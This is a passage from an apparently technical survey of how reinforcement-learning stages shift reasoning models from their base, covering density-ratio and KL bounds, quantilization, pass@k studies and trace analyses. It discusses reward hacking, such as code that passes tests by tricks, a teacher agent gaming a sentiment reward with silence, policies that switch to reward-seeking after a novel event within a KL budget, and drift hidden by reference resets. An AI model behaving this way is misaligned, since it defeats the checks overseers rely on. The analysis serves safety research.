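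If each stage can make an output at most 4 times as probable, ten stages can make it up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable. This limit can be reached if each stage rewards a different property, the properties are independent, and each occurs in a quarter of reference outputs. Conditioning on each property in turn then multiplies the probability of an output that has all ten by four. With a base harm rate of 0.1%, the cap on the harm rate exceeds 100% after five stages, so it no longer excludes anything.

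Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the exact form of the drift when every stage uses the same reward and reaches its optimum. After t stages, the policy is the original base reweighted by exp(t × r/β), which is the same policy that one stage with a penalty of β/t would produce. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes the same equivalence. The table applies the formula with β = 0.5. Its last two columns show how much more probable a right answer becomes under a right-or-wrong reward.

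| Stages | Equivalent single β | General cap | Ratio if the base succeeds 1 time in 8 | Ratio if the base succeeds 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 55 | 7.1 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 8.0 | 957 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 490 million | 8.0 | 1,000 |

Repeating a stage with the same right-or-wrong reward does limited damage, because the ratio levels off at 1 divided by the original success rate. The forum's warning applies most strongly when the reward changes between stages or when the base model almost never succeeds.

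Published training runs meet the first of these conditions. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight consecutive runs on a small reasoning model. The team reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy several times because the penalty for drifting from the reference came to dominate the training objective and slowed improvement. It also added instruction-following tasks in the third run and penalized answers that failed to end properly in the fourth and fifth. The drift penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.0001, which gives a cap of exp(10,000), a number with more than 4,000 digits, for a single stage. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so even a complete record of drift since the first run would leave out those earlier changes.

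Resets can also help learning, apart from any effect on safety. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training with a penalty for moving away from the fixed base model first makes that response exponentially rare, even while average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. With strong penalties and regular resets, training avoids this problem and needs only polynomially many steps. The full proof covers only a simplified model with fixed features. Still, it gives developers a reason to keep updating the reference model, and *Gradient Regularization* also found that resets performed better than weakening the penalty for moving away from the original.

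The measured KL divergence returns to zero each time the reference is reset, so the logged values can stay small throughout a run even when the policy has moved far from its starting point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes runs in which task reward rose steadily while held-out performance fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, and in which the divergence from a frozen reference revealed the drift. It recommends keeping that reference fixed, stopping earlier, and setting β to at least 0.001. These steps may well stabilize training, but at β = 0.001 the formula's cap is exp(1,000), which is too large to bound rare harm.

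### Selecting among candidates in a trace

The caps above apply to complete outputs (trace and answer together), so they cover any search in the trace. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that end in it, so if none of those outputs has become more than t times as probable, neither has the answer. But with the penalties developers use, t is too large for the cap to be useful, so a bound derived from the search itself is worth looking for.

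The summed-cost argument for best-of-N supplies one, and its extension to traces is original here. If a trace proposes candidates Y₁ to Y_K and reports one of them, and the cost c is never negative, then

expected cost of the answer ≤ E[c(Y₁)] + E[c(Y₂)] + … + E[c(Y_K)]

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on one another. The inequality therefore still holds when a model bases its second attempt on an analysis of why the first failed. As with best-of-N, it holds however the model chooses.

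If each of eight candidates is harmful 0.1% of the time, at most 0.8% of answers are harmful. If training has raised the rate to 5% per candidate, the bound becomes 40%. If the candidates were independent, 34% of traces would contain a harmful one. The rate of harmful answers can reach 40% when no trace contains more than one harmful candidate.

The cap on the density ratio also still holds. An answer's probability is at most the expected number of times it appears among the candidates, so if traces contain eight candidates on average, no answer is more than eight times as probable as its share of all candidates. The cap for the single-trace search in the Game of 24 is therefore still eight, as it was for best-of-eight, but it is now relative to the trained model's proposals. A comparison with the pretrained model has to multiply this factor by the effect of training. In the example, amortized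 optimization made harmful candidates 50 times as common, and selection during in-trace search can multiply that by up to eight, for a total of up to 400.

Three features of real traces make the base rate hard to establish.

First, the rate of harmful proposals may change along the trace. A model's first proposal might be harmful 0.1% of the time, but after seven failures the model might try something more drastic. If the rate doubled with each attempt, the rates for eight attempts would sum to 25.5%, compared with the 0.8% estimated from first proposals alone.

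Second, rewarding only the final answer puts no direct pressure on discarded candidates. A model that proposes something harmful and then rejects it can still earn full reward. Its proposals may become more harmful during training without any change in its answers, which would loosen the bound.

Third, the candidates have to be complete answers. If a model instead builds a solution in five steps and chooses among eight options at each, the trace contains only 40 options, but the ratios multiply as they do for a quantilizer that acts repeatedly, and the cap becomes 8⁵, or 32,768. A model can also combine parts of two harmless candidates into a harmful answer that it never listed. Counting the final answer as another candidate makes the inequality true again, but then the bound includes the quantity it was supposed to limit. Candidates that the network considers only in its activations cause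 a similar problem, since nobody can count them or check how harmful they are.

### When trying a candidate has effects

The bound assumes that only the reported answer can do harm. This assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where a wrong expression in the middle of a trace affects nothing outside it, but it fails for a model that tests its ideas by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

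If a model tries eight actions per task and each has a 5% chance of being harmful, it takes 0.4 harmful actions per task on average. If the candidates were text, a good internal evaluator could discard all the harmful ones and bring the actual harm close to zero. It can't prevent harm from actions this way, because the harm occurs before the evaluator scores the result. Selection can still improve the final answer.

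Actions can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a model first switches off a backup and later overwrites the original file. Each action may be harmless when tested separately, because the file survives the first and the backup survives the second, but together they destroy the data. The separately measured harms sum to zero, so the inequality gives the wrong answer unless the harm assigned to each action accounts for everything that came before it.

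Developers can recover the text-only case by running trials in an isolated copy of the environment and carrying out only the chosen action in the real one. The bound then depends on the isolation, because if a trial can reach an outside system, its effects there count toward the total whether or not the model selects it.

### Imitating a trusted policy is not the same as trusting it

Using the pretrained model as the base assumes that it behaves about as safely as the people whose text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption fails when a reinforcement learner can exploit the imitator's uncertainty. For example, if the trained policy matches the imitator exactly, and both have a tiny probability of taking an action that the trusted people never take, the trained policy has zero divergence from the imitator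 but infinite divergence from the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. The variant's program is longer by only the Δ bits needed to describe the event and the reward-seeking behavior. Past data can't distinguish the two because the event has never happened, so the imitator must keep giving the variant at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. A trained policy can therefore switch to near-maximal reward once the event occurs, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however safely the imitated people behaved.

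More data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that are new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

One experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher and earned reward for the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. The untuned Mixtral model served as both the student and the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for a whole episode of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget, and continuing the pattern used almost none of it. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts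 and preferred the untuned model's teacher 89% of the time. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently, and the judge preferred the untuned model 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, and conclude that the agent was further from human behavior than from Mixtral's. They didn't measure this, and they acknowledge that the systems were too weak to show the full predicted failure. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer episodes with the same total KL budget, so spreading the budget over more tokens gave no protection. This matters for reasoning models because a small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long trace.

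The argument weakens KL budgets more than caps on the density ratio. Suppose the imitator switches to reward-seeking with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A KL budget of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, lets the policy switch every time, while a density-ratio cap of 16 limits the probability to about one in 65,000. However, that limit depends on the imitator's own probability of switching, which a record of safe behavior by people doesn't establish.

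Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps the hypotheses with enough support from the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability, one of these hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people. In that case, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than they do, so any KL limit or density-ratio cap relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities sum to less than 1, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for language models. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

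### Quantilizing when the reward is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyze an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states of its environment. They first prove that without assumptions about the errors, no agent can do well. Any true reward has an opposite that would look identical to the agent under a different pattern of errors, and the agent loses under one whatever it gains under the other.

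The positive result assumes that errors affect few states and that good states are plentiful. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with observed reward above a threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have wrong rewards, the best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 3.2% of states lie above it. The chosen state then has at most a 3.2% chance of having a wrong reward, and otherwise its true reward is at least 0.97. The agent loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward, whereas an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

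For reasoning models, the most important assumption is that good states are plentiful. On an easy problem, correct answers far outnumber outputs that pass the checker by a trick, so choosing at random among high scorers is fairly safe. On the hard programming task above, tricks outnumbered honest solutions four to one, so choosing at random among passing outputs would select a trick 80% of the time. The agent's initial tour is another difficulty. Everitt and colleagues measure average reward over an unlimited future, so visiting a bad state once does not lower the average. For a model that has to try a destructive command to learn its reward, the damage from that one attempt can't be ignored.

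Everitt and colleagues also show that outcomes depend heavily on the base distribution. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state, while many others lead to the same corrupt state, which looks slightly better. A soft-max agent, which picks actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their value, almost always ends up in the corrupt state. Its policy is the KL-penalized optimum with a uniform reference distribution over actions, and that reference already reaches the corrupt state in most cases. A quantilizer that chooses uniformly between the two states ends up in the good one half the time. Reasoning traces raise the same issue, since a model can write thousands of different traces that lead to one exploit. A base that weights traces equally gives the exploit far more probability than a base that weights distinct answers equally.

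### What developers could measure

Comparing probabilities token by token is the most direct way to measure a density ratio, because the original model can score any text that the trained model writes. But the result is nearly useless for whole traces. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the ratio for the trace is about 10⁴³, even if only the style changed. The ratio for the final answer can be far smaller, but computing it requires summing the probabilities of every trace that could lead to that answer. The outputs with the largest ratios may also be too rare to appear in a sample.

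Developers can more easily compare how often a defined kind of output occurs. If outputs that trick a test suite make up 0.1% of the original model's attempts and 5% of the trained model's, the ratio for that category is 50. The original model must be the one from before the first stage of reinforcement learning, so developers need to keep a frozen copy of it through every reset. They also need to measure hard prompts separately, because averaging them with easy ones would hide the cases where the cap is loosest.

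Applying the bound on in-trace selection requires auditing all the candidates, including the rejected ones. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen traces and finds no harmful candidates, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of traces on similar prompts contain one. In that case, at most 1% of answers can be harmful, even if the model always picks the worst candidate in its trace. Checking 300 final answers would support the same 1% figure, but only for the way the model currently chooses. The candidate audit still becomes less reliable if the internal evaluator changes, because different verdicts lead to different later proposals. It also requires every serious candidate to appear in the text in a form the reviewer can recognize.

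## Sampling studies of how much best-of-N selection training absorbs

Density ratios for whole traces are hard to estimate, but researchers can easily count correct answers. Their usual metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect judge, because such a judge finds a correct answer whenever the samples include one. Comparing one sample from the trained model with k samples from the base model (here, the model before reinforcement learning) therefore shows how much of this selection the training has absorbed. If the base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If a single sample from the trained model also succeeds 56% of the time,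 training has absorbed best-of-16 on that problem. If it succeeds 23% of the time, training has absorbed only about best-of-5.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, on five benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 19.2% of problems with one sample, 38.6% with four and 47.4% with eight. After training with GRPO, it solved 42.6% with one sample, so training had absorbed the gain from perfect selection among somewhere between four and eight samples. The paper's new method reached 46.6% with one sample, just below the base model's result with eight.

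### Base models catch up when k is large

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on benchmarks from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. A problem counted as solved if at least one of k sampled answers was correct. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning.

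In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

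Even the longest run absorbed only part of the gain available from selection. Yue and colleagues measure the remaining gain by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. Across six training algorithms, this gap was 41 to 45 points on the Omni-MATH test problems and 21 to 23 points on the easier MATH500.

Training also had opposite effects on individual problems, which the averages do not show. It made the model nearly certain to solve some problems and left it with no correct samples on others. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

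Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success at large k. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the pattern held on the remaining 18. They also read the correct traces for the hardest of these problems. For the base model, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one trace with sound reasoning. These checks cover few problems, but the programming results support them, since a program rarely passes a full test suite by luck.

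Reduced randomness in the trained model's outputs explains only part of its loss of coverage. Raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve variety here.

### When training adds solvable problems

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report gains that persist at large k. They took 7- and 14-billion-parameter models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and applied reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then on programming. To test coverage, they sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem in a recent set from LiveCodeBench, a competition programming benchmark. The trained 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024. It also solved 23 problems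 in that set, and 30 in an earlier one, that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts.

The starting model had already been distilled, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning went beyond what the original pretrained model could do. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raises pass@k at every k they tested. But they also report that DeepCoder-14B, a programming model trained from a distilled model, followed the usual pattern, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

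The choice of training problems may matter more. Chen and colleagues removed easy problems as training went on, and in one stage kept only those that the model solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests why this could help. In its experiments, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256, with larger declines as the success rate increased. Pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems, and continued training on problems it already solves may cause much of the loss.

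Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the difference to the order of training stages. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved copies during pretraining. They trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning, and first fine-tuned others on worked solutions to the same questions. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained copy. After fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that without fine-tuning, the model must discover its own solutions instead of refining ones it has already seen.

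However, stage order does not explain the other results. Yue and colleagues trained their mathematics models directly from pretrained ones and still found that the base models scored higher at large k, while Chen and colleagues saw lasting gains after a supervised stage. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, and the curves in the earlier study often crossed at larger k. Direct training was less effective on the harder MATH problems until the team added more mathematics to the pretraining data.

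How to describe the effect remains unsettled even when coverage clearly rises. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints. On GSM8K, its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting pass@256 of 94.5% supports that for most problems, but the 2.4-point rise is what one would expect if training had added some ability.

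### Sharpening as amortized best-of-N

Sharpening here means that training concentrates probability on good answers the model could already produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, turned this idea into a theory in which best-of-N becomes part of the policy. A model draws N responses to each prompt and scores them itself, for example by the probability it assigns to each complete response. After fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, the model tends to produce in one sample what previously took N samples and a round of scoring.

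Because there is no outer evaluator, the model gains only from saved computation, not from new information. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be intractable.

The theory assumes that responses with higher probability under the model tend to be better. This held for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH problems, where correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities. The theory also assumes good coverage, meaning that the base model gives the best response enough probability for sampling to find it. If that probability is 1%, 50 samples include the response about 40% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 459 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the selected responses is optimal in the worst case when coverage is good enough, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid the coverage requirement.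 In their experiments, picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved performance.

The reinforcement learning version rewards a response by the logarithm of its base probability. Putting that reward into the reweighting formula for KL-penalized training gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(log π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

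With β = 1/3, for example, the optimum raises every response's base probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is called a power distribution, and sampling from one requires no training.

A power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, unlike ordinary low-temperature sampling, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. Step A leads to ten equally likely continuations and step B to only one. Raising only the first-step probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing them selects A 84% of the time. But each complete response through A has a probability of just 6%, against 40% for the one through B, so a power distribution with the same exponent selects B 99.5% of the time.

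*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates the power distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects each change so that more probable responses appear more often. The paper reports that a single answer produced this way by a base model with no further training was as accurate as one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. The method takes much more computation per answer, although *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Because the method uses no grader, the result suggests that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning can come from the base model's own probabilities.

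The method did less well in a later test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and below the 11.1% of greedy decoding. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text can favour repetition. The base model's probabilities are an imperfect evaluator, and harder optimization can exploit their errors too.

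### The price of a better first attempt

Liu uses the model of shared strategies to explain why base models overtake trained ones. In this model, training favours whichever strategies succeed most often across all prompts. Suppose that strategy A always works on nine of ten problems, strategy B always works on the tenth, and neither works on the other's problems. A base model that uses A 60% of the time solves 58% of problems on the first attempt. After training to τ = 5, it uses A 98.8% of the time and solves 89%. With three attempts per problem, however, the base model solves 92.1% and the trained model 90.4%, because the trained model hardly ever tries B.

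The general result assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any gain in pass@1 then lowers the success rate on at least one problem, because probability given to one strategy has to come from another. The result can fail if each strategy is merely the best on some problems. If a generalist strategy does nearly as well on every problem, moving probability to it can raise the success rate on some problems without lowering it on any.

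To prove that the base model must overtake the trained model's pass@k at large k, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the hardest problems. Training then takes probability away from every strategy that could solve them. If a generally successful strategy also solves the hardest problems, the two models' pass@k curves need not cross. A designer could forbid training from lowering the success rate on any problem, but when every strategy has problems that only it can solve, this rule also prevents any gain in pass@1.

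Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. This follows partly from Liu's assumption that the list of strategies and the success rate of each are fixed. A real network might learn to carry out a strategy more accurately or combine two of them. Liu checks the theorems on simulated examples and uses them to interpret published curves, but does not measure whether a language model's strategies are specialized in the way the theorems require.

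### A few tokens make the difference

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examined where training changes a model's predictions within individual responses. The team compared the next-token probabilities of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at each position with those of two versions trained by different methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. The base and trained models' probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. Where they differed sharply, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

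To test whether those positions mattered, the team let the base model write and replaced its token with one from the trained model wherever the two models' distributions differed sharply. On the 2024 AIME, an average of 38 effective replacements per response raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, about the level of the SimpleRL model. Matching the DAPO model's 45% took about 280 replacements, or 7.8% of the tokens. Conversely, putting about 29 base-model tokens into each SimpleRL response lowered accuracy back to 8%. The procedure needs the trained model at every position to decide where to intervene, so it can help locate the effect of training but can't replace training.

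These results fit the idea that training steers the base model towards solutions it could already write. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power distributions also differ from the base model mainly at a few uncertain positions. Sparse changes can still make the density ratio too large for a useful quantilization bound. For example, if 38 tokens each become three times as probable, the whole response becomes more than 10^18 times as probable.

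### Training for the best of k attempts

If the user plans to draw k samples and keep the best, training can reward the samples as a group instead of individually. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several 2025 proposals to optimize pass@k directly. For graded scores, the matching objective is max@k, the expected highest score among k samples.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the advantage values for one such method. With groups of 16 outputs and k = 4, ordinary GRPO gives the only correct output in a group an advantage of +3.87, and the pass@4 version gives it +1.73. If 12 outputs are correct, GRPO still gives each of them +0.58, but the pass@4 version gives only +0.02, because almost any four outputs include a correct one. Training for pass@k thus barely changes the policy on problems it often solves, so its outputs can stay more varied.

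Optimizing for one value of k does not always give the best result at that k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, which amounts to optimizing every pass@k at once with weight 1/k. At pass@16, its method did better than a method that trains specifically for pass@16.

If the evaluator is flawed, these objectives could also make exploits harder to find in a small audit. Under max@k, one exploit among k outputs is enough to earn the group the top score, so training puts little pressure on the other outputs to exploit the evaluator too. The policy might then exploit it in only one sample out of 16. No result described here tests this.

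### Correct answers, exploits and hidden searches

All of these measurements count any output that passes the check as a success. Suppose a base model passes a test suite in 5% of attempts (4% honest solutions and 1% tricks) and a trained model passes in 56%. Training has absorbed best-of-16 by this measure, whether tricks still make up a fifth of the passing outputs or have grown to nine-tenths.

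When Chen and colleagues added programming problems with weak tests, which accepted some wrong solutions, to the training data, accuracy on a separate set with strong tests dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write programs that were too slow. If they had evaluated the model with the weak tests, they would have counted some of these failures as successes.

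Pass@k also counts a whole trace as one sample, however many candidates it contains, so the measured absorption is the same whether training has improved the first proposals or added search within the trace. Only better first proposals save computation. With more search, the trace may be several times as long, and training has replaced only the outside judge.

Comparing how often the first proposal in each trace succeeds would help distinguish the two changes. A fair comparison must also account for the searching that base models already do. In one correct trace printed by Yue and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-7B calculated a negative number of residents, rejected this as impossible, and tried other approaches until it reached the right answer.

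## Studies of how traces generate, check and choose answers

Reasoning models often write that an answer is wrong and then try another. Such a trace looks like a search, but the same words could appear if the model had settled on its answer early and wrote the checks only because successful traces in training usually contained them. To show that a trace carried out a search, researchers need evidence on three points:

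1. The trace contains at least two different candidates.
2. The model's judgement of a candidate depends on how good the candidate is. In the Game of 24, replacing a wrong expression with a right one should change the verdict.
3. The answer depends on the judgement. If somebody reverses the verdict on an expression, the model should be more or less likely to report it.

Reading the trace can settle the first point. The other two concern cause and effect, so the best evidence comes from changing the trace's length, a step in it, or a verdict, and seeing what the model then outputs.

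### Small models trained to search

*Stream of Search* (2024), by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, had already fine-tuned models on written-out searches of the kind that Xiang and colleagues propose, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, used such texts to compare searching within one trace with sampling many separate solutions. Their first game was Countdown, which resembles the Game of 24 but has a different target in each puzzle. They ran 500,000 puzzles through a depth-first search program, which follows one line of play until it fails and then returns to an earlier choice. It solved 57% of them. They trained one model on the full search records and another on only the correct solutions. At test time, the first model wrote one long search, while the second wrote many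 short solutions and was credited with solving a puzzle if any of them was right. Both models had 17 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and were compared at equal computation.

Parallel sampling beat a single long search on Countdown, but the long search won on hard Sudoku grids, where Qin and colleagues used models with 38 million parameters. They attribute the difference largely to depth, since a Sudoku solution takes many more dependent steps. They also found that the searching model had copied the program's weaknesses. On Countdown, it tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program, and increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. When one step of each search was left out of the training text, so that the model had to do that step without writing it, the model performed about as well as parallel sampling.

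Reinforcement learning then changed the two Countdown models in different ways. The searching model got better at searching within its trace. It solved nearly 70% of test puzzles when allowed 4,096 tokens, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like the program's. The other model learned to solve in a single attempt puzzles that had previously required best-of-N sampling. It solved a little over 40% of puzzles in one attempt, all of which its earlier version had solved within 64 samples, and drawing more samples now added little.

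The Countdown model nearly meets the standard of proof. Its traces list the candidates, and judging one only requires comparing a number with the target. The model also solved more puzzles with longer traces, so later candidates supplied answers. This shows that a network can search within a trace and that reinforcement learning can improve the search. But the models learned only one game, from scratch, using examples of search, and Qin and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning on Sudoku.

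Without such examples, search may not appear. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning alone on eight kinds of puzzle. In the traces they inspected, the model mostly reasoned without backtracking. It did go back in Countdown, but tended to redo the whole calculation without locating the error. For three of the puzzles, they then wrote demonstrations containing a fixed number of backtracks, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the model's final accuracy.

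| Backtracks per demonstration | Arc-1D (easiest) | Countdown | Sudoku (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Harder games benefited from more backtracking, and two other models showed broadly the same pattern. The two zero scores on Sudoku probably reflect unstable training, because the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 20.8% and 28.0% with the same demonstrations. The best number of backtracks for Sudoku is therefore uncertain, though it was ten for a Llama model.

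The program that wrote the demonstrations for Countdown and Sudoku started from the solution and then added wrong branches as detours. A model that imitates them could learn to write a mistake and its correction even when it was never uncertain. Qin and colleagues also warn that imitation teaches a model to make the mistake before fixing it. The number of backtracks in a trace is therefore poor evidence of search. Still, the content of the demonstrations mattered. When Cai and colleagues paired each puzzle with a trace written for a different one, reinforcement learning almost stopped working, even though the traces kept their form.

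### From the first answer to the last

Comparing the first answer in a large reasoning model's trace with the last is one way to separate better first proposals from search within the trace. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 traces from each model and had a language model mark every line that stated a possible answer. Human reviewers judged about 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

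Models rarely changed an answer once they had stated it. In more than 90% of cases, the next answer confirmed the previous one, and for most models fewer than 2% of these steps replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Average accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the last, although the text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

However, the share of confirmations is a poor measure of how well a model checks its answers. If 92% of first answers are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 92% of them. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later fixes. For Qwen3-8B, the table gives a derived net version of this share, which subtracts any right first answers that the model changed to wrong ones. The last column shows accuracy when a small detector stopped the model at its first answer.

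| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors fixed | Right when stopped at first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 65.0% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 90.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 76.9% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 94.4% |

By this measure, the model fixed two-thirds of its errors on MATH500, the easiest set, and hardly any on AIME 2024. Stopping the model early lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 3.5 points that the model seemed to gain after its first answer. Because stopping early is an intervention, this drop is direct evidence that the later text matters.

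The two methods agree less well on individual benchmarks. On Olympiad Bench and MATH500, the stopped model scored higher than the first answers the language model marked. Some of those marks were probably premature, for example where the model was still computing an intermediate value, so part of the apparent correction on these sets may be measurement error. On AIME, the stopped model scored lower than the marked first answers, perhaps because the detector sometimes fired too soon.

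Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on other models' traces had a similar effect. A model trained on traces with six stated answers beat one trained on traces with a single answer by about 4 points, nearly all of it in the first answer. Raising the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100% did not make the resulting models better at correcting themselves.

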